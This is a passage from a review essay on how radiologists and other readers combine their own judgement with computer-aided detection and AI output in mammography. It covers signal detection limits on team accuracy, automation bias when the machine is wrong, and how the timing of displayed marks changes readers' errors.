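Strigini and colleagues illustrate the consequences with made-up figures that they consider realistic in size. Nine in ten cancers are easy to detect and one in ten is difficult. The detector misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the detector marks them and 18% when it does not, so the marks make little difference. Readers miss 40% of difficult cancers when the detector marks them and 90% when it does not. The designers can cut the detector's miss rate to a tenth of its original value for either easy or difficult cancers, but not both. The table gives the results for reader and detector together. It also gives the detector's own miss rates and the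 result for a perfect detector, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Detector | Cancers the detector misses | Cancers the team misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 0% | 16.6% |

A detector improved on easy cancers has a higher hit rate than one improved on hard cancers, but the team using it finds fewer cancers. A buyer who compared the two detectors by hit rate would therefore choose the wrong one. Even with a detector that marked every cancer, the team would miss 16.6% of cancers, because readers sometimes dismiss correct marks.

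The calculation assumes that readers respond to marks in the same way after the upgrade, although they might become less attentive as the detector improves. Readers in the example also miss far more of the difficult cancers when there is no mark, but, as Strigini and colleagues point out, that doesn't prove that a mark would have helped. These difficult cancers may include some that both reader and detector usually find and others that both usually miss. The marks and the readers' decisions would then be correlated even if the readers ignored the marks, and improving the detector would achieve nothing. The paper models shared errors without measuring them, and it leaves open whether anyone could estimate the covariance in practice.

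### The best a team could do

Signal detection theory gives an upper limit for a team of two observers. If their d′ values are a and b, and r is the correlation between their evidence across images of the same kind (all with targets, or all without), the best possible team has

d′<sub>team</sub>² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

If a detector has a d′ of 1.5 and a reader has a d′ of 2.0, the team can reach 2.5 when their errors are independent (r = 0), but only 2.08 when their errors are correlated at r = 0.5. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the reader alone would find 76% of targets, the team with correlated errors 79%, and the team with independent errors 89%.

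To reach the limit, the team must weight the two observers' evidence in proportion to a − rb and b − ra. With r at 0.5, the reader's evidence should count two and a half times as much as the detector's. With r at 0.75, the detector's weight falls to zero and the team's d′ is 2.0, the same as the reader's. The detector is still a capable one, but all the useful information in its output is already in the reader's evidence. (Above 0.75 the formula gives a gain again, but only if the team counts the detector's evidence negatively, to cancel noise that the two share. It is hard to imagine a radiologist doing that.)

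The formula assumes that both observers' evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for images with and without a target, and that r is the same for both kinds of image. It also assumes that each observer passes on the full strength of the evidence, that someone knows the right weights, and that neither observer searches differently because of the other. Many detectors show only a mark or no mark, so they don't pass on the full strength of their evidence, and this lowers the limit. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, cautions that such assumptions are rarely strictly correct, and shows that quite different ways of combining evidence often lead to similar d′ values. A team's d′ can therefore be used to measure how much the team gained, but not to work out how the person reached the decisions.

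### How people weigh the machine's output

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with the ideal. In three experiments, 113 adults recruited from Flinders University in Australia judged whether a random pattern contained more blue or more orange dots. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid gave its answer first, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. The experimenters generated the aid's errors at random, so the aid and the participants had no shared tendency to err on the same patterns. Blue and orange were the correct answer equally often, so false alarms did not far outnumber correct ones either.

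Participants' d′ was 0.54 higher with the aid than without it, but 1.00 below the ideal and 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to whichever was better, themselves or the aid. Since the aid's d′ was 3.0, these differences imply that people averaged about 2.2 alone and 2.7 with the aid, when 3.7 was possible, so they obtained roughly a third of the available gain. Their accuracy rose from about 84% to 90%, but copying the aid every time would have given them 93%.

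Bartlett and McCarley's preferred explanation is that participants became more willing to answer "orange" after the aid indicated "orange", but shifted their decision criterion only about half as far as they should have. A model in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements fitted the data about equally well. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, which participants could have used to decide when to defer. Those who saw the number did no better than those who did not.

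Later experiments confirmed the shortfall. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved discrimination, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. People came closest to the ideal with poor aids. According to the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), this was only because the best thing to do with a very poor aid is to ignore it.

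Radiologists also make a mistake that the dot experiments could not reveal. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimates of the probability of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participants. Showing participants the clinical history improved diagnosis on average, but showing them the AI's predictions did not.

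The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. They did better with AI help when the AI's prediction was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Help also benefited radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. As in the invented example, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average effect was close to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second error can make the AI's help harmful, but underweighting alone cannot, since a person who gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it. If a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and the AI also rates the image as suspicious, the radiologist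 may take this as confirmation, when the AI may have responded to the same shadow.

An adapted version of the ideal-team formula shows the effect. If the reader has a d′ of 2.0, the detector has a d′ of 1.5 and r is 0.75, the reader should ignore the detector. A reader who weights the two as if they were independent has a d′ of 1.91, worse than working alone. If the same reader distrusts the detector and halves its weight, d′ rises to 1.96. Such distrust would be a mistake if the evidence were independent, but here it partly corrects for the reader's false assumption of independence.

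*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of result more generally. In its model, a more capable AI can even make the team less accurate. If a person trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap in evidence, this can happen once they already have more than half of the AI's evidence, because a stronger AI then gives them more to count twice. Telling users to trust a good system more is therefore risky unless they also know how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

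*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found in a separate experiment that people also gave AI advice too little weight, although the AI was often more accurate than they were. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* offers the plausible explanation that people see working with an aid as teamwork, so they follow some of its advice but also try to contribute something themselves.

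In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists a CAD decision on a mammogram they could not see, together with the software's true and false positive rates and the prevalence of cancer. The radiologists overestimated the probability of cancer whether the CAD decision was positive or negative, and so did 25 people without medical training. This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to, because the radiologists had no image of their own to weigh against the CAD decision, and an estimate that is too high after a negative decision is not a sign of excessive trust in the software. The result does show that publishing a detector's error rates is not enough to make its users interpret its decisions correctly.

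In clinical practice, the weight readers give a machine's result may also depend on whether it is positive or negative. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists using AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They accepted negative AI results more readily than positive ones. But when they overruled the AI, follow-up scans were more likely to support them if they had diagnosed a clot after a negative result than if they had rejected a positive one. This suggests that they were too quick to dismiss some positive results, although a clot can also change between scans.

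### Teams that do gain

The best-known summary of research on human-AI teams, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), is discouraging. It covered 106 studies and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*

Matching its better member is a demanding standard for a team. A team can fall short of it and still be more accurate than the person was without help, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants were. For a hospital that will not let software decide alone, the unaided radiologist is a more relevant standard and an easier one to beat. Even so, radiologists in American clinics were no more accurate with CAD than without it.

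Guo and colleagues also claim to prove that above a certain correlation between a person's errors and a machine's, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. The limit cannot be as general as they state, because in their model an observer's confidence reflects the full strength of the evidence, and under the ideal-team formula two equally good observers can always gain unless r is exactly 1. But the gain may be too small to matter. Two observers with a d′ of 2.0 and an r of 0.9 could reach only 2.05 together.

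Several studies report substantial gains from machine help. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker language model Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. GPT-4o alone would have done even better. The researchers calculate that the ideal weight would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judging whether two photographs showed the same face also improved with an algorithm's help, but on average remained less accurate than the algorithm alone. Those who trusted it gained more, although they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes.

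*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that AI support made radiologists more accurate and consistent, and that an AI model also became more accurate with radiologists' support. The radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the AI's help. That could make the AI more useful, because readers who can tell when their answers are doubtful have a better idea of when to defer to it.

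In the dot, face-matching and GPT-4o experiments, the machine was more accurate than the people it helped, so they could improve by sometimes deferring to it, even if they chose badly when to do so. Most of Agarwal's radiologists were also less accurate than the AI, but the radiologists gained nothing on average, so a strong machine is not sufficient. The radiologists and the AI were looking at the same X-rays, whereas the aid's errors in the dot experiments were independent, and Kong and colleagues found relatively little overlap in ChatBench.

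CAD had neither advantage, since it marked healthy tissue on most mammograms and worked from the same images as the radiologists. If radiologists had only given its marks too little weight, CAD would still have helped somewhat, so the null results in clinics need a further explanation. If shared errors and false marks had already cut the possible gain to a few cancers in every hundred, radiologists would have cancelled it by dismissing only a few of the cancers they had found themselves.

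## Do readers make more mistakes when the machine is wrong?

Readers make more mistakes on images that the machine gets wrong, mainly by missing cancers it failed to mark. The measured loss in performance ranges from about four percentage points to more than thirty, and the largest figures come from small experiments in which the machine was wrong unusually often. False marks have a less consistent effect. Some make readers more suspicious of healthy tissue, but in one recent experiment readers recalled fewer healthy women when they could see the false marks.

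### A British trial with no average effect

Paul Taylor of University College London and colleagues tested CAD with 50 readers from the British screening programme: 30 radiologists, 15 specially trained radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. Each reader judged the same 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the cases were cancers, and 20 of those had been missed at a real screening. CAD had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity.

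The simplest explanation would be that readers ignored the marks. The City University researchers who had modelled shared errors between readers and CAD obtained the trial's data to look more closely. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report that readers' decisions on the same case differed with and without CAD about 28% of the time. Experts often change their minds on a second look, so this alone is not evidence that CAD influenced them. The researchers also noticed that when readers were unsure about a normal case without CAD, their decision with CAD tended to be closer to "no recall". They suspected that the absence of marks had reassured the readers, but an unsure answer about a healthy woman is likely to improve on any rereading.

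A later analysis, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), gives better evidence. It used the written reports to identify which spots each reader had picked out, and focused on 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. These cancers showed 82 separate signs of malignancy. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a sign suspicious if the software had marked it correctly, but 3.7 points less likely if it had not. Over all 82 signs, the change was −0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. False marks made readers 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless spot suspicious.

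Each reader served as their own comparison on the same images, so differences in skill cannot explain these results. The readers did react to the marks, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) examined which readers CAD helped and which it hindered. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, both measured without CAD, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity to the 15 hardest cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). These changes amount to about 32 extra recalls in nearly 2,000 readings for the weaker readers, and about 13 fewer in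 89 for the best.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results. The results may also reflect regression to the mean, because some of the six best readers probably owed their rank partly to luck and would have done worse on a second reading even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this because the ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But on the hardest cancers, the six had higher sensitivity without CAD than the other readers (40% compared with 29%). If that lead was entirely luck, it would account for 11 of the 14.5 points.

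The 2008 analysis reduced this problem by scoring readers on their two readings combined. It still found a loss among the best 10–20% of readers, on signs of moderate difficulty that the software had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that these readers may have found the marks distracting, or may have seen so many false ones that a mark on a doubtful spot made them less suspicious. The harm to good readers is probably real, but 0.145 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

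### When CAD misses two cancers in three

In the trial, CAD missed too few cancers to show how readers handle such cases. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, and selected them so that the software failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. They tried to make the set resemble those in the trial so that readers would not notice how much worse the software performed. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with CAD.

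The readers' sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The researchers then had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD, to find out whether the low sensitivity was just due to hard cases.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
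| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |
| Normal, with false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, since even readers without CAD missed about a third of the cancers. Readers with CAD missed nearly half, and the gap was widest where the software had placed no marks at all.

The main weakness is that the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The CAD group was not obviously less qualified, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with 6 of 19 in the other group. But it also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but correct marks should have helped, so the group may have been somewhat weaker or more reluctant to recall. If that accounts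 for nine points in every row, the loss on unmarked cancers falls from 25 points to 16.

Some of the cancers may also have been invisible. Six senior readers reviewed the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers used their comments to reclassify six cancers as undetectable. Excluding those, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For unmarked cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it. Both differences remained statistically significant, but the comparison for unmarked cancers depends on how two groups of readers judged only five women's mammograms.

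The readers did not seem to notice how bad the software was. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns that readers can feel tiredness but not automation bias (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). The questionnaires fit that warning, although there were only ten.

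### Unmarked cancers in other experiments

Stephen Taplin and colleagues found a smaller loss in 2006 with a stronger design. Nineteen American radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, with and without CAD. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers diagnosed within a year when they worked alone and 62% with CAD. With CAD, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for visible cancers that the software did not mark, but hardly changed for marked cancers (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it).

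These results contradict the product labelling for the CAD system in the British trial. According to Povyakalo and colleagues, the 1998 labelling stated that correct use would not increase the potential for missed lesions compared with routine screening.

Psychologists have studied the effect with volunteers, who can judge far more images than busy radiologists. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 24 people learned to recognise one tumour, which the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. A red box surrounded 60% of the tumours. For another 20% the box was in the wrong place, and the last 20% had no box. When 2% of the images contained a tumour, participants missed 5.6% of the correctly boxed tumours, 14.8% of those with the box elsewhere and 25.8% of those with no box. In a separate experiment without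 boxes, another 24 people missed only 10.2%.

Kunar and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, in which people searching for a letter T among Ls missed more targets without a cue than with one. That difference could arise simply because cues help, so the comparison with a group working without boxes matters.

Even with that comparison, the evidence from Kunar's group is mixed. The participants with boxes judged five times as many rare-target images as those without, so boredom may have contributed to their misses. When later participants with boxes had to look for eight different masses, half of them cancerous, they missed 16.3% of the unboxed cancers at low prevalence, while a group without boxes missed 20.0%. But the group with boxes was much more willing to say yes, and gave false alarms on 32% of the unboxed normal images, compared with 13% in the other group.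 Based on these averages, d′ was about 1.4 with boxes and 2.0 without. The boxes still seem to have made people worse at judging unboxed images, but by increasing false alarms rather than misses.

A box in the wrong place also made people less likely to recognize a cancerous mass as cancer once they had found it. They classified these masses correctly 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box.

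### Wrong output from AI

Newer systems can influence readers more directly, because many give a rating as well as a location. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide on the next step. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

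| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) quotes Dratsch as surprised that even the highly experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the field, were affected. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated and wrong so often.

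A more basic problem is that nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20. The experiment does clearly show that radiologists followed the suggestions, and that the less experienced followed them more.

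*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, did include unaided readings. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI system. The researchers had picked cases so that the AI was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

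On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI, or from ten cancers to five or six. On the normal cases that the AI falsely marked as suspicious, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of these women despite the marks.

Both changes may have been partly unrelated to which cases the AI got right or wrong. Every reader judged the cases without AI first, and a general reluctance to recall in the second round would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Enough reluctance to explain the change on the normal cases would have lowered sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 51%, leaving 12 points of the 32-point drop unexplained. This rough calculation from medians suggests that the AI's failure to mark a cancer is not the only possible cause of the drop.

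The AI itself may have made readers more reluctant to recall patients. It marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so many marks may have had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged something for recall when working alone, but only two did with AI. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who were already worried about the same area.

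### A shorter search or a changed judgement?

When the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader may search the image less thoroughly and never notice the tumour, or may notice a doubtful shadow but decide it is harmless because it has no mark. Alberdi and colleagues thought in 2004 that both were likely. Making readers search before they see the marks could keep their search thorough, but it would not stop them from dismissing a suspicious shadow once they saw that the software had not marked it.

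Kunar's first experiment with red boxes is good evidence that participants searched for less time. The researchers made the tumour easy to recognise once a person looked at it, so there was little room for reinterpretation. At low prevalence, participants also took an average of 0.67 seconds to decide correctly that an image without a box was normal, compared with 0.93 seconds in the experiment without boxes, though more practice may explain some of the difference. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and can rarely check everything. They have to decide when to stop, and the absence of a mark may make them stop sooner.

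For radiologists, the evidence from eye tracking is weaker. On the cancers that the AI missed, Chen's readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers concluded that reduced search effort had led to undetected lesions. But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while the typical reader found little more than half as many of these cancers with AI as without it. Such a small change in searching could have that effect only if the missing fixations would mostly have fallen on tumours. It seems more likely that readers looked at many of these tumours and dismissed them.

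A narrower search does not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and that their accuracy improved. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and reading times were about the same with and without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Shifting attention in this way helps when the AI is right about where to look.

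The 2004 experiment gives some support to both explanations. Readers with CAD used a stricter criterion on unmarked images, recalling 6% of the normal cases, while readers without CAD recalled 12%. If they had only judged doubtful findings more strictly, d′ would have been the same in both groups, and their sensitivity to the unmarked cancers would have been about 32%, compared with 46% without CAD. Their sensitivity was actually 21%, and their d′ was about 0.7, compared with 1.1 without CAD. Less thorough searching could explain the additional loss, but so could a difference in skill between the two groups.

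*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also reports signs of changed judgement, in this case among radiology residents who gave their reasons for revising assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they said they had overlooked a finding about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI. People do not always know why they changed their minds, but these residents reported deferring to the AI on images they had already examined.

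### Is it reasonable to trust an unmarked image?

A reader who becomes less suspicious when there is no mark may be using the evidence sensibly. Alberdi and colleagues raised this defence themselves in 2008. They objected to the word "complacency" and argued that some dependence on CAD may be inevitable when the task is demanding and the software gives so many false marks.

The trial's figures partly support them. In each set of 60 cases, CAD left one or two cancers and between six and eleven normal cases unmarked. Roughly 15% of the unmarked cases were therefore cancers, compared with a third of all cases, so the absence of marks cut the odds of cancer by about two-thirds. Suppose a reader working alone would recall a woman with a 4% chance of cancer. If the absence of marks reduces her odds by that much, her chance falls to about 1.4%, and it may be reasonable not to recall her.

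The defence is much weaker for the cases in which readers most need help. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hardest. Because it left 73% of the hardest cancers without a correct mark, a missing mark is weak evidence against cancer when a finding is subtle. Even if the software never marked harmless spots, a missing mark would reduce the odds of such a cancer by only about a quarter, lowering the woman's chance from 4% to 3% rather than to 1.4%.

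A missing mark is therefore good evidence against an obvious cancer, which a reader would usually recognise anyway, but poor evidence against a subtle one. Readers who have learned from experience that unmarked images are nearly always normal may wrongly assume the same of images with doubtful findings. With only fifteen cancers, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between easy and hard cancers was statistically significant.

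The defence also depends on how reliable the software is now. In the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled in 2004, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, about twice the proportion in the trial. Readers had no way of knowing that at the start. Their trust may have been reasonable given what they had seen before, but it still led them to miss cancers.

The same thing could happen in a hospital by accident. In an editorial quoted in Hall's article, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

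### From test sets to clinics

Critics object that these experiments contain far more cancers and machine errors than readers meet at work. Half of the women in the 2004 set and two thirds of those in Chen's had cancer. Alberdi and colleagues reply that both of their groups saw the same cases, so the number of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. This answers one version of the objection well, but a missing mark might still affect readers differently when cancer is rare.

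The little evidence available suggests that the effect could be larger when tumours are rare. Kunar's participants missed 1.7% of the tumours without a box when half of the images contained a tumour, and 25.8% when tumours were rare. Some of that increase arises because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which Evans and colleagues also found when radiologists looked for the same cancers in their normal work and in a test set. But in Kunar's experiments, the gap in miss rates between participants with boxes and those without also grew, from one percentage point when tumours were common to almost 16 when they were rare.

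The rate of machine errors matters in a different way. A reader's overall result depends on how many cancers the machine misses as well as on how badly the reader does when it misses them. If the machine misses a share m of cancers, the reader's sensitivity falls by D on those cancers and rises by G on the rest, then

change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × G − m × D

In Chen's set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers (m). If D was 32 points, the AI would have had to raise sensitivity by about 17 points on the cancers it marked to make up for the loss. If it missed only 10% of cancers in a clinic and D stayed the same, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough. Sensitivity can therefore fall sharply on the cancers the AI misses and still improve overall.

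However, D may change with the machine's error rate. Readers who often see the machine fail may check its work more carefully than readers who rarely see it fail. An experiment in which the machine errs often could therefore overestimate how often readers are misled in practice, but underestimate how likely any one error is to mislead them. None of these experiments varied the error rate while keeping the images the same, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

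Clinical data cannot settle the question either. The 107 American radiologists who worked both with and without CAD were less sensitive with it, as one would expect if the absence of a mark misled them, but Lehman and colleagues did not report which cancers the software had marked. For old CAD, Taplin's result is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, because the same radiologists read every image both ways and the set was fairly large. If CAD missed a quarter of cancers, as it did in the British trial, and sensitivity fell by 7 points on those, radiologists would miss about two more cancers in every hundred. A difference that small would have been hard to detect even in the largest clinical study.

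## Does the way machine output is shown change the errors?

Changing when and how a detector's marks appear changes people's errors, but often reduces one kind while increasing another. When marks appear only after an unaided search, people are less easily misled by wrong marks but ignore more correct ones. Some of the evidence comes from students who had never read a mammogram, and most of the rest comes from professionals working on test sets, so it is better evidence of how people react to marks than of how many more cancers a clinic would find.

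### Marks that appear after the search

The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to look at a mammogram unaided before they use CAD. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested whether that order reduces errors. The 20 participants, from the University of Warwick, had an average age of 19 and no training in mammography. For each type of display, they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer pasted in for the experiment. As in Kunar's earlier experiments, a red box surrounded 60% of the cancers, and for another 20% the box was in the wrong place. A quarter of the normal images also had a box.

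Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were there from the start, and 21% when the boxes appeared only after a first answer, which participants could then change. False alarms did not increase significantly with the delay, but the miss rate for correctly boxed cancers rose from 6% to 11%. The delay made no significant difference to how often participants missed cancers without a box, the kind that British readers using CAD had missed most often.

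Most of the improvement came on cancer images with a box in the wrong place. Kunar suspects that participants took the late box as a sign that they had overlooked something, and changed their answer to "present". If so, many of the extra hits were accidental, because participants did not have to point to the cancer. But false alarms should then also have increased on normal images with a box, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that participants had often found the cancer before the misplaced box could distract them.

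The more cancers the detector marks correctly, the less worthwhile the delay is, because of the five-point loss on those cancers. Kunar's averages imply that the two displays would lead to the same number of misses if the detector correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers. The lower figure applies if the averages weight the three kinds of cancer image equally, and the higher one if they weight them by number of images. The simulated detector correctly marked only 60%. With a detector that marked 90%, people would probably find more cancers if they saw the marks at once, provided they reacted to them in the same way.

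*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's conclusions immediately, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional answer. The accuracy figures in the table cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

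| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong about more than a third of the findings, and this AI was wrong about 6%. The one-third threshold is only a rough guide because the differences are small compared with their margins of error. Deciding first did not clearly take longer, since average times were almost identical (191 and 189 seconds).

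The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI output made very little use of it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's conclusions. Less experienced readers may be more willing to reconsider. The ten residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed 9.7% of their classifications after seeing the AI output. Their sensitivity to suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, judged against an expert consensus. None of the residents saw the AI output from the start, so the study can't show whether the delay helped.

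### Marks on request

Software can also hide the marks until the reader asks for them. In Kunar's other experiment, 20 participants gave a first answer and then chose whether to see the boxes. They viewed the boxes on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer, so they were poor at recognising when they needed help. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were shown from the start, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

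Radiologists may ask for help more often than Kunar's participants did. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists classify 15 mammograms with a simulated AI system that showed its suggestions only when they clicked a button. The radiologists did so for 84% of the mammograms. The reason may be their expertise, or that they had only 15 cases to judge, while Kunar's participants had a thousand. Having to ask did not protect them from bad advice. They classified 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

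Researchers in the Netherlands developed a more selective system. When a reader clicks on a suspicious spot, the workstation shows whether CAD has marked it and how suspicious CAD rated it, while marks elsewhere stay hidden. The design is based on the assumption that radiologists misjudge tumours more often than they overlook them, and so need more help interpreting suspicious spots than finding them.

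In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms judged 120 cases with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Forty of the cases contained a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening. The table shows the share of cancers that readers located, averaged over false alarm rates of up to 10%. The last column shows the results after the researchers used a formula to combine the readers' scores with CAD's.

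| Readers | Without CAD | With CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (4) | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Non-radiologists (5) | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |

The non-radiologists improved most with the system, although they had done as well as the radiologists without it. One of the four radiologists did worse with the system. As a group, the radiologists achieved a little over half of the formula's gain, which fits the evidence that people give a machine's output too little weight.

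The system raised the radiologists' average time per case only slightly, from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds. Its bigger drawback is that it can't alert them to places they overlook. On average, more than half of the 546 false marks stayed hidden from the radiologists, which spared them a good deal of distraction. But an average of 6.5 of the 41 correct marks were in places that they neither clicked on nor reported. Conventional CAD would have drawn their attention to those places.

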